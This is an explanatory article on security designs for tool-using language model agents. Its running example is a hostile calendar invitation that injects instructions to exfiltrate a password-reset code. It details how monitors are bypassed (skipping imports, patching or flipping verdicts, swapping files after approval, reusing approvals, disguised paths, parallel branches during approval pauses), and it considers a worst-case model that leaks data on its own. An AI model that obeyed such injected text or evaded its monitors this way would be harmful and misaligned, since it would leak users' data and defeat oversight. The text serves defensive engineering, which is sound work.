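# Security architecture patterns for tool-using language model agents and what they assume can be trusted

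## Agents, prompt injection and what "trusted" means

A language model agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model requests. It acts through tools, which are functions that read a calendar, search a mailbox, send a message, open a web page or run a command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. To fulfil that one request, the agent has to search the mailbox, retrieve messages and write to disk. Agents are useful because they read material from many places and act with their user's authority. The same combination creates their main security problem, which is that anyone who can put text where an agent will read it may be able to steer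 what the agent does.

Security architectures for agents use the software around the model to limit the damage when a prompt injection succeeds. Some check each tool call, some keep outsiders' text away from the model that plans, and some rely on sandboxes or a person's approval. All of them depend on certain components working properly, but those components differ a good deal between architectures.

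### The agent loop

A user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox and calendar to send today's schedule to their boss. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses this example several times. The program that runs the assistant combines the request with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is text giving the name of a function and its arguments. Here it returns the tool call `calendar.read(today)`. The program recognises the call, runs the calendar function, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The model now has the day's entries in its input and requests a second call, `email.write`, with the schedule as the body and the boss's address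 as the recipient. The program sends the message, appends a confirmation and calls the model once more. This time the model returns only a line telling the user that the schedule has been sent, and the loop ends because the output contains no tool call.

In this sequence, the model only outputs text, and the program sends the email. The program holds the mailbox credentials, connects to the mail server and runs the function. If it doesn't run the function, no email is sent. People often speak as though the model itself acted, which is harmless in conversation but misleading in security work. The program is ordinary software that engineers can read, test and change. In the simplest agents it executes every call it receives, but engineers can make it refuse some calls.

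### Prompt injection

Suppose an outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation for the same day. Its description field contains an instruction to find a password-reset code in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. The model receives the invitation with the rest of the calendar. If it then requests a mail search for the code, followed by an `email.write` to the outside address, the attack has worked, even though the program ran as designed. The schedule request and the hostile invitation are the running example.

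This is a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that makes it act on an attacker's instructions. The example is realistic. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites work by Nassi and others in which an email invitation let attackers locate a target, extract data and switch on a boiler. Some authors distinguish direct injections, which the person using the system types in, from indirect ones, which arrive in third-party data as the invitation does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both.

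Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a source such as a web form ends up inside a database command and changes what the command does. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as part of the command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models will get an equivalent defence. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside the model and "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is the small unit of text that a model reads and predicts.

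Model developers try to supply the missing boundary with roles. They wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark it as standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning, its reply or the output of a tool. They then train the model to give these roles different authority, so that it can take instructions from a user but should treat a tool result only as information. Ye and colleagues tested whether the tags control how the model represents roles internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag and trained a simple classifier to infer the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag itself. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where it classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability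 of 85%. The probability was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, when the probability for the user role was only 2%. The internal role therefore depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the tags.

The hostile invitation is an example of text that sounds like a user but appears in a tool result. In one of the models that Ye and colleagues examined, the classifier scored such text at 88% for user text and 9% for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion between roles to 70% where it found the most. This correlation could have another cause, but they also ran a related experiment with injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they rephrased the text to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell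 from 61% to 10%, which is fairly direct evidence that the attacks succeeded because of their style. The six models in that experiment were all OpenAI releases from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Low attack success rates on a benchmark do not show that a model will reliably resist prompt injection. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an injection because it recognizes the text as tool output, or because the request resembles attacks from its training. The second kind of resistance fails when the attack is unfamiliar. They cite studies in which human attackers and adaptive methods came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are worth having but do not create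 a hard security boundary.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why training models to ignore every instruction that does not come from the user would break agents that people want. Tool documentation has to influence an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not use the tool. An agent that summarises an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, may find that the issue depends on another one and reasonably decide to summarise both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from, which models track badly, and by how far the text changes the task.

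The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. It advises designers to regard a model as "inherently confusable" and to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. In the case of the schedule assistant, that attacker could search the user's mailbox and send mail from it.

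### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a component is trusted if its failure would break the security guarantee, whether or not it has earned that trust. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it behaves as required. In the assistant described so far, the model is trusted because the reset code stays secret only as long as the model disregards the invitation. On the evidence above, the model is not trustworthy, at least not for that job.

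The trusted computing base is the set of a system's trusted components. For the schedule assistant, it includes the program that runs the loop, the calendar and mail functions, the operating system beneath them, the service that verifies who the user is, and the model. Everything outside the base can misbehave without breaking the guarantee. Designers try to keep the base small because showing that its components are trustworthy takes a lot of work. The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel for which researchers proved mathematically that the C code meets its specification. The proof was possible because the kernel was built to be small.

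Whether a component belongs to the trusted computing base depends on the guarantee in question. If the program refuses every message to an address outside the company, the guarantee that no mail reaches strangers no longer depends on the model, but the guarantee that the boss receives an accurate schedule still does. The question "is the model trusted?" therefore can't be answered without specifying what the system is supposed to prevent.

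Christodorescu and colleagues define the trusted computing base as the components and assumptions that an attacker cannot influence. Under the definition used here, a component can be in the base even if an attacker can easily influence it, and such components are the most important to find. Christodorescu and colleagues also observe that including a language model makes the base probabilistic. Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs in the base at all.

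### Principles from older systems

The designs for agents borrow heavily from earlier work on operating systems and servers, most of it older than language models by decades.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine, but now a user with legitimate access might be hostile and could run his own programs. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user is authorised to do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

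The study set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Without this, nobody can know that the other two hold.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system performed input and output on the program's behalf, and most of it ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.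 An agent can fail the requirements in the same way. A check inside the program's tool-calling code is not always invoked if the agent also has a command-line tool that can send mail without going through that code. Anderson also made clear that a reference monitor depends on correct identification of users, protected communication with them and working hardware.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The schedule request requires only reading one day of one calendar and sending one message to one person. A typical assistant can search the whole mailbox and write to anyone, and the attack in the example uses only these extra privileges. Complete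 mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, which is close to Anderson's second requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. This causes particular trouble for agents because every tool call in the plain agent loop comes from the model, and the call does not show whether the user's sentence or the outsider's invitation prompted it.

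Their glossary also defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. The term matters for Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

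Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the output had been correct when its author wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, with no way to keep them apart. Checking file names would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and users sometimes had good reason to write there. His remedy was to have the user give the compiler a capability for the output file, which both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

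The schedule assistant is this sort of deputy because it uses the user's authority over the mailbox to act on text from a stranger. The NCSC also compares prompt injection to the confused deputy, but The Record reports the agency's view that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models. That seems right about the model alone. Hardy could have his compiler specify which authority it was using for each file, but a model cannot reliably identify which passage in its input led to a given call. This leaves open whether the program around the model can keep the authorities separate.

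The last of the older ideas comes from server software. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, into two processes. Most of the code runs in an unprivileged process that handles all network traffic, and so all hostile input. A small privileged process, the monitor, performs the few operations that need special rights. The unprivileged process must request each of these operations. The monitor checks each request against a table of what is permitted at that stage of the login, and terminates if the request is forbidden. The interface is narrow by design. For example, the unprivileged process can request a digital signature but never receives the signing key.

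This is privilege separation, which assumes that an attacker might take complete control of the unprivileged part. The paper describing it reports that it contained the damage from known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that nobody knew of when it was built. But once a user has logged in, the unprivileged process runs with that user's ordinary rights, including access to their files. An agent does nearly all its work in the equivalent of this phase, with the user's authority, so a division that only keeps the agent from having administrator rights would not protect the reset code.

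### Three assumptions about the model

These older works assumed different threats. Hardy's compiler contained no hostile code, but a user's input caused it to misuse its authority. Provos and colleagues designed for a process under an attacker's control, and Anderson wrote of a user "presumed malicious". A designer of agents must likewise decide whether to treat the model as a program without hostile intent that input can misdirect, or as one that may be hostile.

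The plain loop is safe if the model behaves correctly, which here means doing what the user asked, treating the invitation as a calendar entry and sending the schedule to the boss. Few security researchers would openly defend the assumption that the model will behave correctly, but any design in which the model alone decides whether to follow instructions in a passage depends on it.

A weaker assumption is that the model serves its user unless text it reads misleads it. Most work on prompt injection starts from this assumption. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose instead that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. Under this rule, a plan the model made before reading untrusted input, such as a calendar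 entry, is treated as trusted.

The worst-case assumption is that the model may do anything its interfaces allow, whether because of faulty training, tampering or an aim that conflicts with the user's. Such a model could look for the reset code even when the calendar contains no hostile text, or include the code in the schedule it sends to the boss. The assumption also covers ordinary errors. The model might pick the wrong John Doe from the address book without any hostile text causing the mistake, and a defence that only controls hostile text will not catch it. Designers can adopt this assumption without believing the model is hostile, because the aim is a guarantee that would hold even if it were.

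Each pattern has to be judged against all three assumptions, because protection under one does not carry over to the next. If the program makes the model commit to a list of tool calls and recipients before it reads the calendar, the invitation can no longer add a message to an outside address. But a worst-case model can still put that message on the list at the start.

Many measurements of these patterns come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks with simulated tools, such as email and banking, and plants injections in the data the tools return. It measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Because the attack always arrives in the data, the results apply to models that can be misled. The benchmark can reveal flaws, but finding none doesn't show that a system is secure. Anderson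 saw the same limit in teams that tested computers by trying to break into them.

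## Checking every tool call outside the model

Ordinary software runs the tool calls that a model requests, so a designer can put a check between the request and the tool. This check is Anderson's reference monitor applied to agents. The monitor compares each call with a policy, a set of rules for allowing or denying calls, and the tool runs only if the policy allows the call. The result is the same whether the model requested the call because of a hostile invitation, a mistake or an aim of its own, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise a prompt injection.

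A simpler alternative is to tell the model to ask permission before doing anything dangerous. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave three models from different families that instruction and asked them to rule on 150 cases, five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as permission and let every dangerous operation through. Even at the models' most repeatable settings, runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time. The instruction may still be worth including, but it can't serve as the security boundary.

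### The monitor as a state machine

A monitor can be described as a set of states, a starting state and a function δ. The function takes the current state *s* and a call *c*, which consists of a tool name and its arguments, and returns a decision *d* and a new state *s′*:

δ(*s*, *c*) = (*d*, *s′*), where *d* is either "allow" or "deny".

The program runs the tool only when *d* is "allow". The state records what has happened so far. Without it, the monitor could not apply rules about sequences of calls.

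Suppose the schedule assistant's monitor has two states, *clean* and *exposed*. It starts clean and becomes exposed as soon as the agent reads the calendar or the mailbox, since either may contain text from outsiders. While the state is clean, the agent may write to anyone. Once it is exposed, the agent may write only to addresses inside the company. If the model obeys the hostile invitation and then returns to its task, the monitor handles the calls as follows:

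| Requested call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `calendar.read(today)` | clean | allow | exposed |
| `email.search("reset code")` | exposed | allow | exposed |
| `email.write` to the outside address | exposed | deny | exposed |
| `email.write` to the boss | exposed | allow | exposed |

The attack gets the model to run the search, which puts the reset code in the model's input. The rule then blocks the email to the attacker but lets the schedule reach the boss. The rule is crude and would also stop the user from sending the schedule to a client at another company. Policy languages such as Progent allow finer rules, and some monitors withdraw a tool when the state changes, but the mechanism is the same.

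*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which a small client forwards each of an agent's tool calls to a separate server and enforces the server's decision. Adding the client to an agent takes about ten lines of code. The server's rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target address and the session history, and they can also send a call to a person for review. The paper does not measure how many attacks the design stops. Although the rules are on another machine, the design still relies on the client, which runs beside the agent, to forward every call and enforce every decision.

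### Tampering with the check

Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof. Many current checks for agents are Python libraries that the agent's own program imports, and *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists three ways to bypass them that need no bug in the library. The agent's code can leave out the import, so that the check never runs. It can replace the library's checking function with one that approves everything. It can also let the check run and then change the verdict from "denied" to "allowed" before the rest of the program reads it. All three work because the library and the agent run in the same process, with shared memory and privileges.

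How serious this is depends on the agent's tools. A model can replace a function in the surrounding program if it can run Python in the same process or write the agent's code, but not if it can only request a calendar read or an email. Coding agents often have this kind of access, so an in-process check is a weak choice for them even when it would be adequate for the schedule assistant.

Son's remedy is to put the check in the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges. Governed MCP is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which agents discover and call tools. It runs on Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son wrote. The agent runs in a sandbox that cannot address the kernel's memory, and it can reach tools only through functions the kernel supplies. A gateway checks each call's format, the agent's trust level and its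 rate of calls, and searches the arguments for known attack patterns. It then uses a language model to assess whether the action is dangerous, and finally applies a list of fixed principles. If the language model is unavailable, the gateway denies every call.

Running the check in a separate process with its own privileges gives much of the same protection with far less engineering. Provos and colleagues similarly separated OpenSSH's monitor from the code that handled network traffic. In either arrangement, the agent cannot edit the check but may still be able to bypass it.

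### Paths around the check

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, offer controls that seem to provide complete mediation. A developer can mark a step as needing approval, and the run pauses until a person decides. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether anything could still happen during the pause.

The tests used small workflows without a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. In the most important test, one step started two branches at the same time. One branch asked for approval, and the other performed an action that stood for something like sending an email. In all five frameworks that offer approval before execution, the pause stopped only the branch that had asked. The other branch still performed its action, so clicking "reject" afterward could not prevent it. The five were LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex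 Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. A sixth, CrewAI, lets a person review an action only after the tool has run.

Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 actions scheduled for later steps did. The fault therefore lies in scheduling, and training the model would not fix it.

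It is harder to say how often this would happen in practice. In tests of live models on three tasks chosen because they tend to provoke the fault, actions went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. The fault occurred every time a model requested the relevant calls together, but Khan's test program had placed the approval request and the action on separate branches, which nearly guaranteed that result. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers, the models mostly made consequential calls one at a time. Khan therefore calls the gap latent in everyday use, but an attacker can trigger it. When a support ticket contained an injected instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and each of those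 refunds went through during the pause.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a monitor in a separate process and a good example of a state machine in working code. Every action carries the identity of its run, a key that identifies the action within the run, and a flag for whether it needs approval. The state consists of four collections: cancelled runs, released actions, rejected actions and actions awaiting a decision. When a tool submits an action, SoundGate goes through these steps in order:

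1. If the run is in the cancelled set, refuse.
2. If it has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, record the action as released and let it proceed.

If the email to the boss needs approval, SoundGate holds it at step 4 when the tool submits it. Once the user approves, SoundGate releases the email and records the release. Some frameworks rerun the interrupted step from the beginning after a pause, so the tool submits the same email again. SoundGate refuses the duplicate at step 2, and the boss receives only one email. If the user cancels the run, SoundGate refuses any call from a thread still working in the background at step 1. None of the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate leaked, while the runs without it leaked 215 times.

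That result holds only for tools that submit their actions. A developer has to put each tool in a wrapper, about 22 lines of Python that request a decision from SoundGate and act only on a release. If the developer forgets one tool, it fails open, running without a check or an error message. Khan's solution is to have the operating system block every network destination except SoundGate for the process that runs the tools. A forgotten tool then fails closed, with a network error on its first attempt, and somebody notices. Files and memory shared with other processes need separate restrictions. Complete mediation is still necessary, but it depends on a few operating system settings instead of on each developer remembering to wrap every tool.

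A designer who tries to mediate every path can still miscount the paths. The first version of Governed MCP claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system were mediated, but it counted them from a list that was wrong. Son has since withdrawn the claim and published a correction. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which 43 pass through the gateway. Ten of the other 16 only read descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six reach resources without any check, and they include the system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) for sending and receiving messages. These gaps are in the calls open to ordinary programs. The gateway does cover all 20 registered tools and every function with side effects that the sandbox offers to agents.

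Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, start from the effect of an action instead of from a list of functions. They call the system closed for an action *a* if this condition holds:

Every available path that can produce an effect equivalent to *a* either goes through the authorisation for *a* or is blocked.

For the schedule assistant, let *a* be "send text to an outside address". The function `email.write` is one way to do this. A command-line tool could also start a mail program, and a web tool could post a message through a webmail page. The calendar tool may be another way, because creating an event with an outside guest usually sends that guest an invitation, and the event description can contain a reset code. A monitor that checks only `email.write` therefore fails to keep the code inside the company, even though it mediates every call to that function.

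Li and colleagues applied this test to SpecHarness, their system for turning an agent's instructions into checkable requirements. They mapped the tools, subprocesses and file stores that the agent could reach and ran 1,628 stress cases against the surfaces they hoped to mediate. The cases exposed 11 bypasses, four through subprocesses, three through the handling of file paths, and the rest through alternative or fallback routes. The team dropped the affected surfaces from its claim that nothing could bypass the check. Only 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements from a benchmark of 87 tasks qualified for a check before the action. For the other 140, SpecHarness inspects the result afterwards in an isolated workspace. This is reasonable for a badly formatted spreadsheet, which the agent can repair, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

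The 44% is informative because Li and colleagues were trying to get a high number and reported what survived the audit. Their guarantee still depends on mapping everything the agent can reach and correctly judging which effects count as equivalent. A test can cover the calendar invitation only if someone has thought to include it.

### Small enough to verify

Anderson's remaining requirement was that the monitor be small enough to analyse completely. Although SoundGate's five steps look simple, Khan's testing found two errors in the code that implements them. If a tool resubmitted a held action with the approval flag switched off, SoundGate released the action but left the old request waiting, so a later approval could release it again. A late rejection could also put an action in both the released and rejected collections.

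Khan fixed both and proved the main safety properties of a mathematical model of the decision logic for any number of runs and actions. To check that the running program matches the model, Khan fed both the same 12 million random operations and found no difference in their outputs. This is strong testing but, as Khan acknowledges, not a proof about the running code. The compiler, the standard library, the operating system and the code that authenticates approvals remain in the trusted computing base.

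Governed MCP is at the other extreme, with a kernel of about 194,000 lines of Rust. Anderson thought GCOS III impossible to analyse at a similar size, counted in single machine instructions rather than lines of source code. Governed MCP also relies heavily on a language model inside the gateway to detect dangerous calls. On a set of 101 calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full gateway caught 30 of the 37 dangerous ones, but only 10 without the model's verdict. Moving the model into the kernel protects it from tampering, but the kernel is large, and nobody can verify the model's decisions as they could verify SoundGate's five steps.

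### The gap between what is checked and what runs

A monitor that checks every tool call can still approve one thing while the program runs another. Suppose the agent writes a script to a file and asks to run it. The monitor reads the file and approves, but the agent overwrites the file before the program runs it, so the program runs code that nobody checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Governed MCP has a version of it, which Son places outside the threat model. The gateway checks a file path as text, and the tool only later works out which file the path refers to. When several agent threads run at once, the path may refer to a different file by then.

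Jing designed an architecture around this gap, with four roles standing between the agent and the operating system:

- A planner drafts the action.
- A policy gate rules on it.
- An executor, which alone has the privileges to act, checks the approval again and runs the action.
- An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent can submit an action as a structured record, with an operation from a fixed list and full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command. Jing assumes the agent is the attacker and may word its actions deceptively, change files after approval or reuse old approvals. The agent cannot alter the gate, the policy or the log.

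When the gate approves a file, it records a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact bytes. The gate and the executor both recompute the digest before the file runs, and any change to the file produces a mismatch. Each approval works only once, and the executor records its use. Jing added both features after attacks succeeded without them. The first implementation took a digest of the described intention instead of the file, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the new one. The system also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval until Jing made approvals single-use, which raised the figure to 100%.

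The same question applies to SoundGate, where an approval covers a run and a key. If the key is only "refund" and an order number, the approval doesn't fix the refund amount, but it does if the developer builds the key from a hash of all the arguments. Binding is limited in every system because a digest covers only the bytes that went into it. If an approved script downloads more code when it runs, the approval doesn't cover that code.

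Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberately broken set-ups. Attacks succeeded in 98.3% of cases when the agent acted directly, 30.8% with the version that had no operating-system sandbox, and 7.7% with the full system, so the checks on actions account for most of the improvement. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks, which is about six of the 54 and too few for a precise estimate. The figure was 20.4% before Jing reviewed the refusals case by case.

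Jing alone designed the defence, wrote the attacks and decided the correct answers. Jing froze the benchmark before testing any version, which prevents later adjustment, but it still contains only attacks Jing thought of. The 7.7% also depends partly on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall success rate was almost the same, at 7.6%, but often different attacks succeeded. The comparison between versions is therefore more useful than the final percentage, and an independent attacker would probably succeed more than 7.7% of the time.

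### Clicks, tool calls, web requests and system calls

A designer also has to choose the level at which the monitor works. The same email looks different at each one:

| Level | Visible to the monitor | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes | A click at a position on the screen, followed by typed characters | Whether the click sends a message, saves it or deletes it |
| Tool calls | `email.write` with its recipient and text | What the tool's code does after it starts |
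| Web requests | A request to the mail service with the recipient and text | Actions that stay on the local machine |
| System calls | A process connecting to the mail server | The recipient, if the program encrypts the message first |

Tool calls are a natural place to check the schedule assistant because their arguments include the recipient. But Christodorescu and colleagues warn that checks at this level can leave gaps, since agents lack the stable layers that operating systems place between an application and its resources. For example, when a tool runs shell commands, the monitor receives a string of text, and the same command can be written in many ways. Jing's disguised attacks refer to a protected file through environment variables, relative paths, shortened file names or a different programming language, so a rule that searches for the file's usual name misses them. Structured records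 avoid this problem for the operations on the list, but a general shell is meant for operations that are not on a list.

Browser agents have the opposite difficulty, because their tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a policy about screen positions would mean very little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandboxing framework that enforces its policies on web requests instead. The browser has to send a request before anything changes on a website, and the request shows what the change is. In their example, an agent has the task of commenting on issue 745 in GitLab, so its policy should let it only open that issue and submit a comment. The buttons for commenting on the issue and closing it are near each other on the screen, but their web requests specify different operations on a named issue, so ceLLMate can allow one and refuse the other.

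This approach requires trusting the website's developers to describe what each request means. If they describe a request wrongly, the monitor will enforce the wrong rule. The monitor must also be placed where it can read requests before the browser encrypts them. Deriving the right policy automatically from the user's sentence is still an open problem.

System calls are the hardest level to bypass because a program can't use the network or a file without the kernel. But they also reveal the least about what the agent is doing. At this level, the email to the boss and the email to the attacker are both connections to the same mail server. Khan's arrangement gets around this by using two levels. The kernel forces all network traffic through SoundGate, which decides whether to allow actions that still have recognisable names and arguments. Neither check would be enough alone, and combining them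 seems a better model for agents than looking for one perfect level.

### What has to be trusted

These monitors can enforce their rules without trusting the model. If every way of sending mail goes through the schedule assistant's monitor, the agent can't email the reset code to an outside address after it has read the calendar. This holds whether the invitation misled the model or, in the worst case, the model went looking for the code by itself. The boss still has to rely on the model for an accurate schedule.

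This design replaces trust in the model with trust in the monitor's placement, code and policy. Placement includes the wrappers around tools, the list of other routes to the same effect and the operating-system settings that close those routes. An attacker who controls a wrapper can skip the check, so Khan excludes that case from SoundGate's guarantee. The code includes whatever supplies the monitor with facts. For example, Luo and colleagues' server bases its decisions partly on the role and trust level that the agent's side reports, so a false report can lead to a wrong decision even when the rules are correct.

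No proof about the monitor can show that its policy is adequate. Under the two-state policy above, a worst-case model can copy the reset code into the schedule and email it to the boss. The monitor will allow the message because the rule restricts who may receive mail but not what the mail contains.

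## Deciding what a tool call may do

The two-state policy for the schedule assistant was easy to write because it did not depend on the user's request, but this also meant that it let the agent search the whole mailbox for a task that needed only the calendar. A policy that allows only what the task requires would prevent that, but someone or something has to work out those requirements.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why it is harder to decide what an agent may do than what an ordinary app may do. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and chooses its permissions from a fixed list. Other people can then read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed purpose or fixed code to analyse, and its task is unknown until the user types it in ordinary language.

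### One GitLab issue, two tasks

Suppose the browser agent has finished commenting on GitLab issue 745, and the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent still has to read the issue, but it no longer has any reason to comment.

The safest response is to clear the agent's context and derive a new policy from the second request, but the agent then loses everything it learned earlier in the session. If it keeps its context, the model that derives the new policy may also read comments that strangers left on the issue. A commenter might write that the summary will make no sense without issue 746, which could be good advice or the first step of an attack. The policy has to change as the work goes on, and the reason for changing it often comes from untrusted text.

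Designers have tried four main sources of policy, which rely on different things:

| Source of policy | Information it uses | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an administrator | What the organisation wants in every task | The administrator's foresight |
| Labels on tools and agents | The kind of tool and the path information has taken | Every label, and the general rules about labels |
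| Rules that a model generates and updates | The user's request, then the results of tool calls | The model's reading of the request, and whoever approves new permissions |
| Rules compiled by an isolated model | The user's request and a vetted record of the tools | The model's reading of the request, the record, and whatever grants permissions the model left out |

### Rules and labels set in advance

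An administrator can forbid all mail to addresses outside the company. No text that the agent reads can change this rule, and no model has to interpret it. But the same rule applies to every task. If the administrator allows email so that the agent can write to Alice when asked, the agent can also send email when the user only wants a summary of unread messages, and could leak data that way.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which applies rules to kinds of tools instead of individual ones. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, meaning that programs cannot relax the rules the system imposes on them. Each tool has five labels, which record whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trusted or unfiltered;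 and whether that output is personal. Agents and document databases have labels too.

SEAgent also keeps a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases. A rule consists of a path through this graph, a condition on the labels along it, and a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. For example, one rule denies a call that would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity if information has reached the call from a tool with unfiltered external output.

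Rules about paths can stop attacks that can't be detected from a single call. Ji and colleagues describe a home system in which the user installs a web-browsing agent from an unknown developer. The agent has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and has permission to unlock the door, so its call looks normal. SEAgent blocks the call because the path begins at an agent labelled unfiltered. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, and the graph provides the information his compiler lacked about who made the request.

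The labels are less helpful for the schedule assistant. If an administrator labels the calendar as external and unfiltered, because outsiders can send invitations, the rule above blocks both the email to the attacker and the one to the boss. If the label is "trusted", the rule blocks neither. SEAgent's rules can include a condition on the recipient, which would distinguish the two emails, but the right recipient depends on the task.

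Ji and colleagues report that SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. They used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure its effect on ordinary work, and accuracy there was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than an unprotected agent's. A language model drafted the labels and people corrected them. In one set of tests, SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks, both after the agent had used Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it "trusted" in practice. That would prevent these false alarms, but SEAgent would then treat text that anyone can edit as safe to act on.

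SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their privileges only when outside input prompts them to, so they designed it to protect against a misled model. None of their published rules would stop a worst-case model from deleting the user's files if it had read nothing unfiltered.

### Progent's rules for a single task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy for each task and use ordinary software to enforce it. A rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and sets conditions on its arguments. In a lightly simplified form of Progent's notation, a rule for the schedule assistant is:

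`allow email.write when { to == "boss@example.com" }`

A second rule would allow `calendar.read` for today's date, and the task needs nothing more. When the agent requests a call, Progent checks that tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call and returns an error message with an instruction to try something else and continue with the user's task.

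Under these two rules, the agent can read the calendar and write to the boss. The hostile invitation can't make it search the mailbox, because neither rule allows `email.search`. This improves on the two-state policy, which allowed the search and relied on blocking the later email. With the search blocked, even a worst-case model can't copy the reset code from the mailbox into the schedule.

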